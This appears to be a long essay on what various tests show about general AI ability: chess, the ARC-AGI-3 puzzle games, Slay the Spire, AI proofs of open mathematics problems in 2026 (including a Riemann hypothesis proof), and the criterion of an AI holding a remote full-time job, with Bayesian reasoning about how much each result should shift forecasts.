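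The computer scientist Ernest Davis had seen the weakness of the test a little earlier, after a match that Kasparov won. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, and could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". He also recalled, while allowing for hindsight, that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

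### Where the inference failed

The argument from chess to general intelligence has three steps:

1. People have to think in order to play chess well.
2. Therefore a machine that plays chess well is thinking.
3. Therefore it can do other things that require thought.

Deep Blue had no bearing on the first step, which is a claim about people. The second step failed because it assumes that any system must do a task the way people do it, and Deep Blue played chess differently. The third step was never tested, because nobody had a chess machine that thought in the relevant sense.

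Newer engines suggest that Hearst was wrong about more than brute force, because a program can recognise good positions at a glance without being broadly intelligent. Bhaskar and colleagues use a neural network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at a nearly superhuman level without a search. It relies on what it has learned to detect in a position, including tactical continuations. That is closer to what Hearst's experts did, but the network outputs only preferences among legal moves and the chances of a win, draw or loss.

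Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the more general observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, can be easy for computers, while tasks a small child does without effort, such as recognising objects and picking them up, can be very hard for them. How difficult a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much general ability a machine needs for it. Anyone who proposes a strict test has to ask how a machine could pass it without general ability, and people who know how to build such systems can answer that better than people who are good at the task.

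Hofstadter has changed his mind in stages. In a profile excerpted by Longreads, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because, in his view, the program's play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He has also written that Deep Blue taught people that chess is "more mechanical than we had realized". At a meeting at Google in 2014, he admitted that his prediction had been "dead wrong". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who was present, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the improvement of chess programs first made him doubt that powerful AI was far off. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he publicly gave up much of his scepticism.

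These reactions are more compatible than they seem. Deep Blue's win was good evidence that Hofstadter could misjudge which tasks need broad intelligence, even though it was almost no evidence that Deep Blue was broadly intelligent. He therefore had a reason to hold his other predictions less firmly.

### Three chess tests

"AI can play chess" may refer to any of three achievements, and each supports a different conclusion.

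**A purpose-built engine beats the best humans.** Deep Blue did this in 1997. AlphaZero later learned from games against itself, with no handwritten scoring formula, and surpassed the strongest engines that used one. That was evidence about how far machine learning could go without human examples, but another win by an engine would add none.

**A general-purpose language model plays well without an engine.** Progress has been recent and uneven. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models that did well at mathematics and programming, and the best reached a rating of only 758, about the level of an average online player. Bhaskar and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, against 2730 for the median grandmaster on the same scale. A player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so Gemini, 529 points behind,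 should score about 5% against the median grandmaster.

These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. A public leaderboard that also estimates ratings from real games puts GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 500 points lower, at about 1590. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2240, GPT-6 Astra at about 2000 and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1870. The margins of error are wide because some of these models have played barely a dozen games. Fable's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time. If the errors are independent, it has about an even chance of trying at least one illegal move in a forty-move game, which few people who know the rules would do.

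Chess strength also doesn't follow general ability closely, even among language models. On the same leaderboard, GPT-4 has a rating of 6, well below a program that moves at random, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older and generally weaker kind of model, is rated above 1600. Winning at chess would show that a language model can keep track of an exact position and plan over many moves, though it would show less if the developer had trained the model specifically for chess. It would add little evidence of the model's breadth, which would already be visible in the letters and programs it can write.

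Ren and Khoja gave an 80% chance that a general frontier language model will beat a super grandmaster, one of the few dozen strongest players in the world, by the end of 2028. The word "general" matters because a much smaller model, Queen, already comes close to grandmaster strength. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by connecting a small language model to the Leela network, so the language model can read the network's internal representation of the board while it writes a move and an explanation. Over seven rounds of training on its own improved analyses, Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

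Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that without the Leela network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and its rating fell to 514. That comparison is a little unfair to the language model, since the researchers had trained it to rely on the network, and it might have learned more chess alone. Still, most of the playing strength evidently comes from the Leela network. Some bettors have tried to exclude such help by barring a model from using anything outside its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. Queen would satisfy that rule, because its weights include the Leela network.

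Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could watch a chess game on video and judge touch-move violations about as reliably as a careful person who knows the rules. Under the touch-move rule, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if it has a legal move. To meet the threshold, the AI must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of the cases that people find ambiguous. Outsiders must also have had ample opportunity to search for real games that it misjudges.

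This reverses the usual order of difficulty, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. A beginner can see a hand close around a king, but a program has to track fingers among crowded pieces and tell a grab from an accidental brush. The Chess.com article *Touch-move Rule* treats two questions as crucial: whether the player touched the piece and whether the touch was intentional. People do not always answer them well. ChessTV reports that footage from the 2025 World Cup appeared to show grandmaster Parham Maghsoodloo touching his king and then moving a pawn, but the arbiter did not intervene and his opponent made no claim.

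Passing would show that an AI can combine vision, knowledge of the rules and a judgement of someone's intention. It would not necessarily show broad ability, because the terms do not require a general-purpose model and a company could train a narrow program for the job. FIDE, the international chess federation, already describes a video review system for such disputes, based on idChess, which informs the arbiter, who makes the decision.

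As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, nobody appears to have published a test of a current model against Ren and Khoja's terms. If nobody does so in time, the prediction will fail because it went untested, and its failure will be weak evidence about what AI can do.

### ARC-AGI-3

Hofstadter's mistake has a close parallel. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine intelligence, launched a set of puzzle games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored under 1%.

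The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. An AI beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions than people do, on average, in private games it has never seen. The designers meant this rule to stop systems from winning by trying everything, as computers had done in chess. They recall in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI began to solve the games.

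The threshold lasted about six months. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% in its best run, and a run at a different setting used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 100%, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Whether AI has passed the test depends on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra achieved its 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but ARC Prize reports that the model scored at most 62.7% on the standard one. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the notes alone, but now reports both scores.

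The adapted set-up may be fair. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out tools made to solve the benchmark and allows general settings available to every customer. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he drew this distinction months after the launch, in response to a dispute over OpenAI's scores. If two people had bet in March on whether AI would "beat ARC-AGI-3" by the end of the year, both could now claim to have won.

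ARC Prize did not regard a pass on its benchmark as a sign of AGI, by which it means a system that can learn anything people can, with no more effort. It recalls warning at the launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result, it reported meaningful progress towards generalisation, but noted that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Because ARC Prize had given the warning before the result, repeating it afterwards did not change the standard. However, the warning also meant that the benchmark could never have settled an argument about AGI. ARC Prize describes the gap it measures between AI and humans as "definitionally a moving target", and plans new tests as AI masters the old ones.

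Astra's pass is still more informative than Deep Blue's, because a general-purpose model achieved it on games it had not seen. The main doubt is how much the model had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles of a given type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this, deliberate or not, happened with its two earlier benchmarks. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' numerical code for colours although nobody had mentioned it. If a developer did the same with interactive games, high scores would partly reflect practice at that type of game, and would be weaker evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar job.

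### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI's work on Slay the Spire, a commercial video game, directly addresses the question of prior knowledge. The player builds a deck of cards and fights a long series of battles, and the AI has to play by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models could barely beat the game at first, but six months later were winning more than nine in ten runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs.

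At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is nearly a decade old and the models' training data probably included a lot about it, so the researchers also tested the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, and top humans win about 95% of runs on it, but the result suggests that memorised advice does not explain all of the models' success.

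According to the same newsletter, no model, including Astra, could reliably do Epoch's own work to the required standard. A sceptic who had named Slay the Spire as their threshold would have had to change their mind, but that would not have helped settle the disagreement about jobs.

### What weak tests are good for

Weak tests are cheap and quick, and they leave little to argue about. A game of chess against Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 35 cents at one of its better settings. In the Manifold prediction market *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, a player rated about 1900 offers to be the opponent. In April 2026 traders gave a 21% chance that any model announced before 2027 would win. Carbon's leaderboard rating converts to roughly 2130 on the player's scale, which would make it a clear favourite. That estimate is uncertain, but a few games would check it in an evening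 without a panel of judges.

Games also have no ceiling that developers can reach early. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a Google DeepMind announcement, Kelly (2026) calls them an "objective proving ground" whose difficulty rises with the strength of the competition. The announcement adds poker and the deception game Werewolf because people usually make real-world decisions without the complete information that chess players have.

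When a test is easy, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it, as in the chess row of the likelihood table. An AI that cannot get through a game without trying an illegal move has failed at something any competent colleague could learn in an afternoon. Losing to a grandmaster would show almost nothing, since nearly everyone who holds a remote job would lose too.

Epoch AI chooses games on similar grounds. It looks for somewhat obscure games at which AI starts out weak but has no obvious barrier to improving, because working out an unfamiliar game resembles learning a new job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, which was a reason to doubt that AI would learn a job while doing it. Such results go out of date quickly, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so a report of a failure should give the date and the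 name of the model.

Several weak tests can also give stronger evidence together. If a pass on each of three games is 1.5 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, and the results are independent in either case, passing all three has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. But if the results share a cause, such as the developer having trained its model on thousands of games, a model that passes the first test is likely to pass the other two, and the combined ratio may be hardly more than 1.5.

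## Proving new mathematics

New mathematics seemed a stricter test than chess because no program can look up the proof of an open problem. In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher sceptical of language models, set a threshold for them in mathematics. Wyeth wrote that they "have never done anything important", and called this a crux. By Wyeth's account, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, made no novel connection in any science, and written nothing that people would want to read even a year later.

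The AI safety researcher Abram Demski then asked other members of an online forum for counterexamples. Demski's own example was a rumour that a language model had helped a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. The model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea online. Wyeth predicted that nobody would find a sound example. When a commenter complained that people can argue away any supposed insight, Wyeth replied that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

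That threshold is clearer than most. It specifies an achievement, a kind of system and a belief. But it has no deadline, and it leaves open how much help the model may have, which was the subject of much of the later argument.

### Borderline cases

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, had already found a new cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, of which no three lie on a line. A language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search, and a few of them generated the set. The commenter who raised this case noted that mathematicians were already interested in the problem and that the result was not easy to reproduce. Someone objected in reply that the language model only wrote programs for a larger system that did the proving, and that DeepMind could not simply leave the system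 running to get more theorems.

In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, the language models contributed ideas. They came up with an interesting conjecture and, without having seen the authors' proof, found a more elegant one. But they also wrote many wrong proofs, and the authors had to pick out the good one. Wyeth objected that people had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. Wyeth also wondered whether the authors had used the models to save time or only to see what the models could do. If it was only to see what they could do, the conjecture was arguably constructed for an AI to prove.

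A result from Google's AI co-scientist looked less impressive after commenters examined it. Penadés and his colleagues had asked the system a question whose answer they had found but not yet published, and one of its five hypotheses matched their answer. One commenter pointed out that the more hypotheses a system offers, the more likely one is to sound right. Another found that the researchers had published a related finding and given it to the system.

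A result is new only if the answer was in neither the training data nor the prompt. Researchers may unknowingly include clues in the prompt that make an unpublished answer easy to work out. But "new" cannot mean that every idea in a proof is unprecedented, because most published mathematics would fail that test.

The easiest way to judge a problem's importance is to check whether mathematicians wanted an answer before anyone gave the problem to an AI. If they did, they cannot have invented it to make the AI look good. Wyeth's rule ensures this, but it also allows some very minor problems. For example, one commenter's programs had settled recognised open cases in combinatorial design that the commenter admitted were relatively easy.

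"By the AI" is harder to define, because research includes choosing the problem, supplying ideas and rejecting the ones that fail. One commenter argued that mathematicians also think up five half-baked ideas and reject four, so a model that supplies the ideas deserves part of the credit even if a person does the rejecting. Anyone who gives people all the credit until an AI can do everything alone will miss the gradual progress and see a sudden leap. Wyeth partly agreed, saying that the Ghrist paper justified a slight update and that it would be "pretty convincing" if such collaborations became mainstream and outcompeted mathematicians working alone.

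### The Olympiad forecast

An exam avoids most of these difficulties. In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. Each estimated the probability that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

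In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and neither model solved the sixth.

Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio for gold was about 2. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have moved from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour after the gold, but only to 48% without one. Both forecasters had thought gold improbable, so the result was better evidence that both had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that only one of them understood AI. It was also weak evidence of AI's ability to do research, since Olympiad problems already have solutions.

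### What AI proved in 2026

Smaller results came first. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 solved part of an open problem that a researcher had spent several weeks on, and another mathematician solved the rest with GPT-5.4 Pro.

The first clear pass of Wyeth's test on a famous problem came on 20 May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that in 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. The Mathematical Association of America reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then improved the model's result to growth faster than *n* to the power 1.014.

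People did very little to guide the model, which answers the main objection to FunSearch. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. OpenAI was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the result the first that an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

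The MAA's account gives the model less credit for new ideas. The model pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong and persistently applied known approaches until it found a counterexample. But the account adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity, and it would be odd to hold an AI to a higher standard of originality than a student.

In October OpenAI repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. It posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and got results on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of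 the results each came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. If true, it would show how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that Claude spent a day and a half coordinating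 about 60 copies of itself, after staff had told it to "believe in yourself". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October and that human experts have since worked through the proof.

Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge explains who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the matching situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". One obstacle was that the argument imitates an older proof about functions, which relies on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. The substitute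 was a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested its length. Alpöge mentions tens of contributions like this.

Some other 2026 results are harder to classify. On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two central problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts explains them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Gil Kalai discusses them in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Linear programming means finding the best plan under many simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan is at one of its corners. One result is an algorithm that takes a number of arithmetic steps that depends on the number of limits and quantities but not on how many digits the figures have. The other disproves the conjecture that a reasonably short path of edges always joins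 any two corners, so a method that moves along the edges cannot be quick from every starting corner.

DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about number systems, followed on 2 December. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* credits the proof to a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Like Alpöge's work, the proof would have passed a rule that required only an essential contribution from the AI, but not one that allowed no expert help.

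Even a vague prompt can reflect expertise. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture while he watched the World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. Knowing which famous conjecture might be false and feasible to disprove is a large part of a mathematician's skill.

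The models have passed by Wyeth's own standard. Wyeth has conceded a bet to another forum member, Daniel, congratulating him on "getting this right" and adding that they had both hoped Daniel would lose. Whatever the bet's exact terms, we can't infer Wyeth's new timeline from the concession.

### A target chosen in advance

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees the Riemann proof as different in kind from the earlier ones because for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other result in mathematics, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With the earlier proofs, a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. OpenAI's October release is open to that suspicion, since the company tried about 4,000 problems and published the successes.

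Forecasters did not expect it so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution in about 2035, and in July it had predicted one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem, a group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050.

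The proof is weaker evidence for AGI than the size of the surprise suggests, because optimists hardly expected it in 2026 either. If an optimist had given it a 2% chance and a sceptic 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 2, no more than for the Olympiad gold. Traders may have overlooked this when they raised the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction.

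### The overall rate of discovery

Announcements are also a poor guide to the pace of discovery, because nobody announces the problems that remain open. METR's August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, therefore looks for a change in the total rate of discovery, whether by people or AI. It finds a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics and none in optimisation.

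AI's effect on discovery is clearest in software vulnerabilities. Vulnerability reports for OpenSSL, a program that secures internet connections, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. For mathematics, METR's note uses lists of problems that experts compiled before AI could contribute. Researchers had settled just under two problems a year since 2019 from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. In 2026 AI helped settle one and a half of them, and the Jacobian conjecture, which was on another list, was also settled. METR calls this weak evidence. Submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. This evidence predates the October release and the Riemann proof, so METR's assessment of mathematics is probably too cautious now.

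METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running optimisation records, which include the training time of a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the efficiency of file compression. This is more surprising, because most of the records are scored automatically and so ought to suit AI. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Automatic scoring is evidently not enough by itself for AI to speed up progress. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, that some fields may be intrinsically harder for AI, and that companies may keep improvements to their own algorithms secret.

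### The argument over FrontierMath

Around the end of 2025, before any of the famous proofs, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about what a weaker result would show. The hypothetical result was a score of 80% by June 2027 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for AI, with answers that a computer can check. One member asked how much such a score would change the other's view on whether AI would show "genuine creativity" in at least one field by 2033.

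The questioner thought success on the hardest problems had to be some evidence that AI would prove new mathematics. Mathematicians had designed those problems, unlike IQ test questions, to resemble parts of their own research. Research mathematics also suits a question-and-answer format unusually well, because much of it already has the form "prove this". And a person who dismisses every success short of the final achievement can never get a warning that it is coming. The questioner asked only for a noticeable change in belief, not for a belief above 50%.

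The respondent could cite the record of earlier benchmarks. Language models had done well on written tests since GPT-4 in 2023, and over a billion people used them, but the respondent knew of no notable idea from one that was both original and correct. AI's skill at translation had not ended the demand for translators, and demand for radiologists was still growing almost ten years after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them within five. Even if the benchmark scores carried over to research mathematics, the effect might stay within one field, as AlphaFold's did. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, draws a similar lesson from Deep Blue.

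When pressed for something that would count, the respondent named an AI that behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat. A kitten explores an unfamiliar room and learns from a few mistakes without being set a problem. An AI that could do the same would have an ability that proving any number of theorems would not demonstrate, so the answer has merit. But it is nearly unusable as a threshold, because it has no deadline and two observers could watch the same robot play and disagree about whether it was curious.

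The questioner, the more optimistic of the two, had guessed that there was a 60% chance of AI producing proofs good enough for respectable mid-ranking journals within six to nine years. It did so within months, so both had expected progress to be far too slow. The respondent's observation that models had produced no notable original idea went out of date just as quickly. The respondent can consistently keep the same belief about AGI, having said plainly that mathematics was not a crux for it, but Wyeth had said that it was and so cannot consistently do the same.

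Still, the respondent gave no probability that AI would reach research mathematics, so they made no prediction on this point that could be proved wrong. Someone who rejects a proposed crux should at least say how likely they think the event is. If they expect it, they can reasonably keep their views when it happens. But if they would have given it a 5% chance, its happening shows that they were wrong about some aspect of AI, even if not about AGI.

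### Proofs check themselves, and most work does not

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Yet volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

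1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof-checkers, by different programmers, accepted every step.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Masullo had worked without AI, and an expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

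Automatic checking helps an AI as much as it helps the judges. If each of a model's attempts at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct one, and the checker will find it. An assistant who sent a client 300 replies, only one of them correct, would be useless. OpenAI's October model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. That is extraordinary for open problems, and no person could match it. Its failures waste only computing time, whereas in most jobs a colleague has to find and fix each one. Developers can also use a checker to train a model by rewarding the attempts that pass.

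Even in mathematics, checking a proof by computer covers only part of the work. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore does not verify the written one. No program can decide whether a theorem was worth proving or explain why it is true. An employee spends much of the day on such questions, for example whether a report answers what the client meant to ask.

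Yudkowsky replies that the methods should make AI good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Thane Ruthenis is more doubtful that skill in mathematics will carry over to other fields, but suggests that models with good research judgement only in mathematics and machine learning might still invent a new kind of AI that generalises better. Ability in testable fields could then lead indirectly to general ability. METR's flat records for optimisation are some evidence against this, but they include only public records up to August, and a company that had found such improvements would have reason to hide them. Williams thinks it just as possible that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

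The two colleagues therefore need to consider a third view, that AI might advance fast where a computer can check the answer and slowly elsewhere. Suppose the sceptic began 2026 with 30% on fast progress everywhere, 20% on fast progress only where answers are checkable, and 50% on slow progress everywhere. Suppose a year of proofs like this one had a 1% chance if progress was slow everywhere and a 50% chance under either of the other views. Bayes' rule then gives 59% for fast everywhere, 39% for fast only where checkable, and 2% for slow everywhere.

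Slow progress everywhere is nearly ruled out, and the sceptic's belief in fast progress everywhere has almost doubled. But the odds between fast progress everywhere and the checkable view are still three to two, because the proofs were equally likely under both. A sceptic who had started with 50% on the checkable view and 20% on slow progress everywhere would have raised their belief in fast progress everywhere only from 30% to 37%. This second sceptic would not be inventing an excuse after the fact, because Steve Newman's slow scenario, written around the start of 2025, already had models doing impressive mathematics while agents failed at open-ended work. To distinguish between the two remaining views, the colleagues need a result from work that no program can check.

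## Holding a remote full-time job

Most remote jobs consist largely of work that no program can check. For example, an insurance clerk judges whether a customer's claim about a burst pipe is believable, and a recruiter guesses which of two candidates will stay. The sceptic's original threshold, an AI that holds a remote full-time job within two years, could therefore help show whether AI is advancing fast everywhere or only where a computer can check the answer.

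Some jobs would be much better than others for testing whether AI progress is fast everywhere or only on checkable work. Automated tests check much of a software engineer's work, so an AI might have a 50% chance of holding an engineering job under either view, and a pass would favour neither. Looking after a charity's donors is harder to check. Suppose an AI had a 30% chance of holding that job if progress is fast everywhere and a 2% chance if it is fast only on checkable work. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 15, raising the odds in favour of fast progress everywhere from 3:2 to more than 20:1.

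### What "holds a job" leaves open

"A remote full-time job" could mean copying figures from scanned invoices into a spreadsheet or running a bank's legal department. A narrow program might be able to do the invoice job. Suppose the chance of a pass was 70% under fast progress and 20% under slow progress. The likelihood ratio would then be only 3.5, and a pass would raise the sceptic's belief in fast progress from 30% to 60%, compared with 93% in the earlier example.

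The length of the job matters because small daily risks add up. An AI with a 1% chance each day of making a mistake bad enough to get it dismissed has a 99% chance of surviving its first day, but only about a 28% chance of lasting six months, or roughly 125 working days. Over six months it also has to remember what someone promised a client in January and stop making the errors its manager pointed out in February, which a one-day trial doesn't test.

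Supervision is harder to define. In a discussion of the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *My AI Opinions* (2026), a technical team leader writes that some tasks that used to take a developer about a week now take a one-hour planning meeting and two hours of work by Claude, supervised by a senior engineer. An engineer still decides what to build and checks the result, and the team spends about a third of its time reviewing code, so Claude has a developer's job at that company only under a loose definition of holding a job.

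*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a stricter attempt. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of a person's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it, but stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would have filled the gaps. With that much help, though, Mollick would be running a small business with an excellent assistant, which falls well short of the very strict test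 set by the 20-minute limit.

Some human help is hidden from the employer. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, has complained that driverless cars rely on remote staff, and that companies have only moved the people "to somewhere where you can't see them". A firm that sells an AI bookkeeper could likewise hide human bookkeepers who take over whenever the software gets stuck.

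An employer who doesn't know that the worker is an AI will judge its work without prejudice, but the AI would have to pass an identity check and a video interview, so the test would partly measure impersonation. More probably, a person would get hired and have the AI do the work, but then the person would hold the job. Employees already use AI without telling anyone. In the discussion of Alexander's essay, one public-sector worker whose office blocks ordinary AI models had used Claude on a personal laptop at home and saved about half an hour. An employer who knows the worker is an AI may quietly give the awkward parts of the job to colleagues, or keep the AI on for the publicity.

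Someone also has to decide whether the work is good enough. Mollick asked Fable to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was childish, with readers ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself. An employer who had to sell the course would have sent back the first version, even though a judge who checked only facts would have accepted it.

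### Versions already in use

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He imagined an agent that a company would onboard "like a new human hire" and that would message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and work alone on projects that take a person weeks. His description sets strict requirements for independence and breadth, but it doesn't specify the job, how long the agent must hold it, or who would judge its performance.

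Ren and Khoja gave a 65% chance that someone will develop such a worker by the end of 2027. They count a system that its developer uses only internally. That makes sense if the question is what AI can do, because a company may keep its best system to itself. But the developer would then be both the AI's employer and the main source of evidence about its performance, so the test would lose one of its main advantages, an independent employer.

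The critic of *AI 2027* who talked about an engineer's workstation proposed a much shorter test, a single day's work. It was hard because nobody would prepare the task and the model would have to succeed reliably in general coding. The critic expected models to succeed occasionally on any task and regularly in a few narrow areas. Models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so whether the prediction holds depends mainly on what counts as "reliably" and on whether the model can work from whatever is on the workstation, without a planning meeting beforehand.

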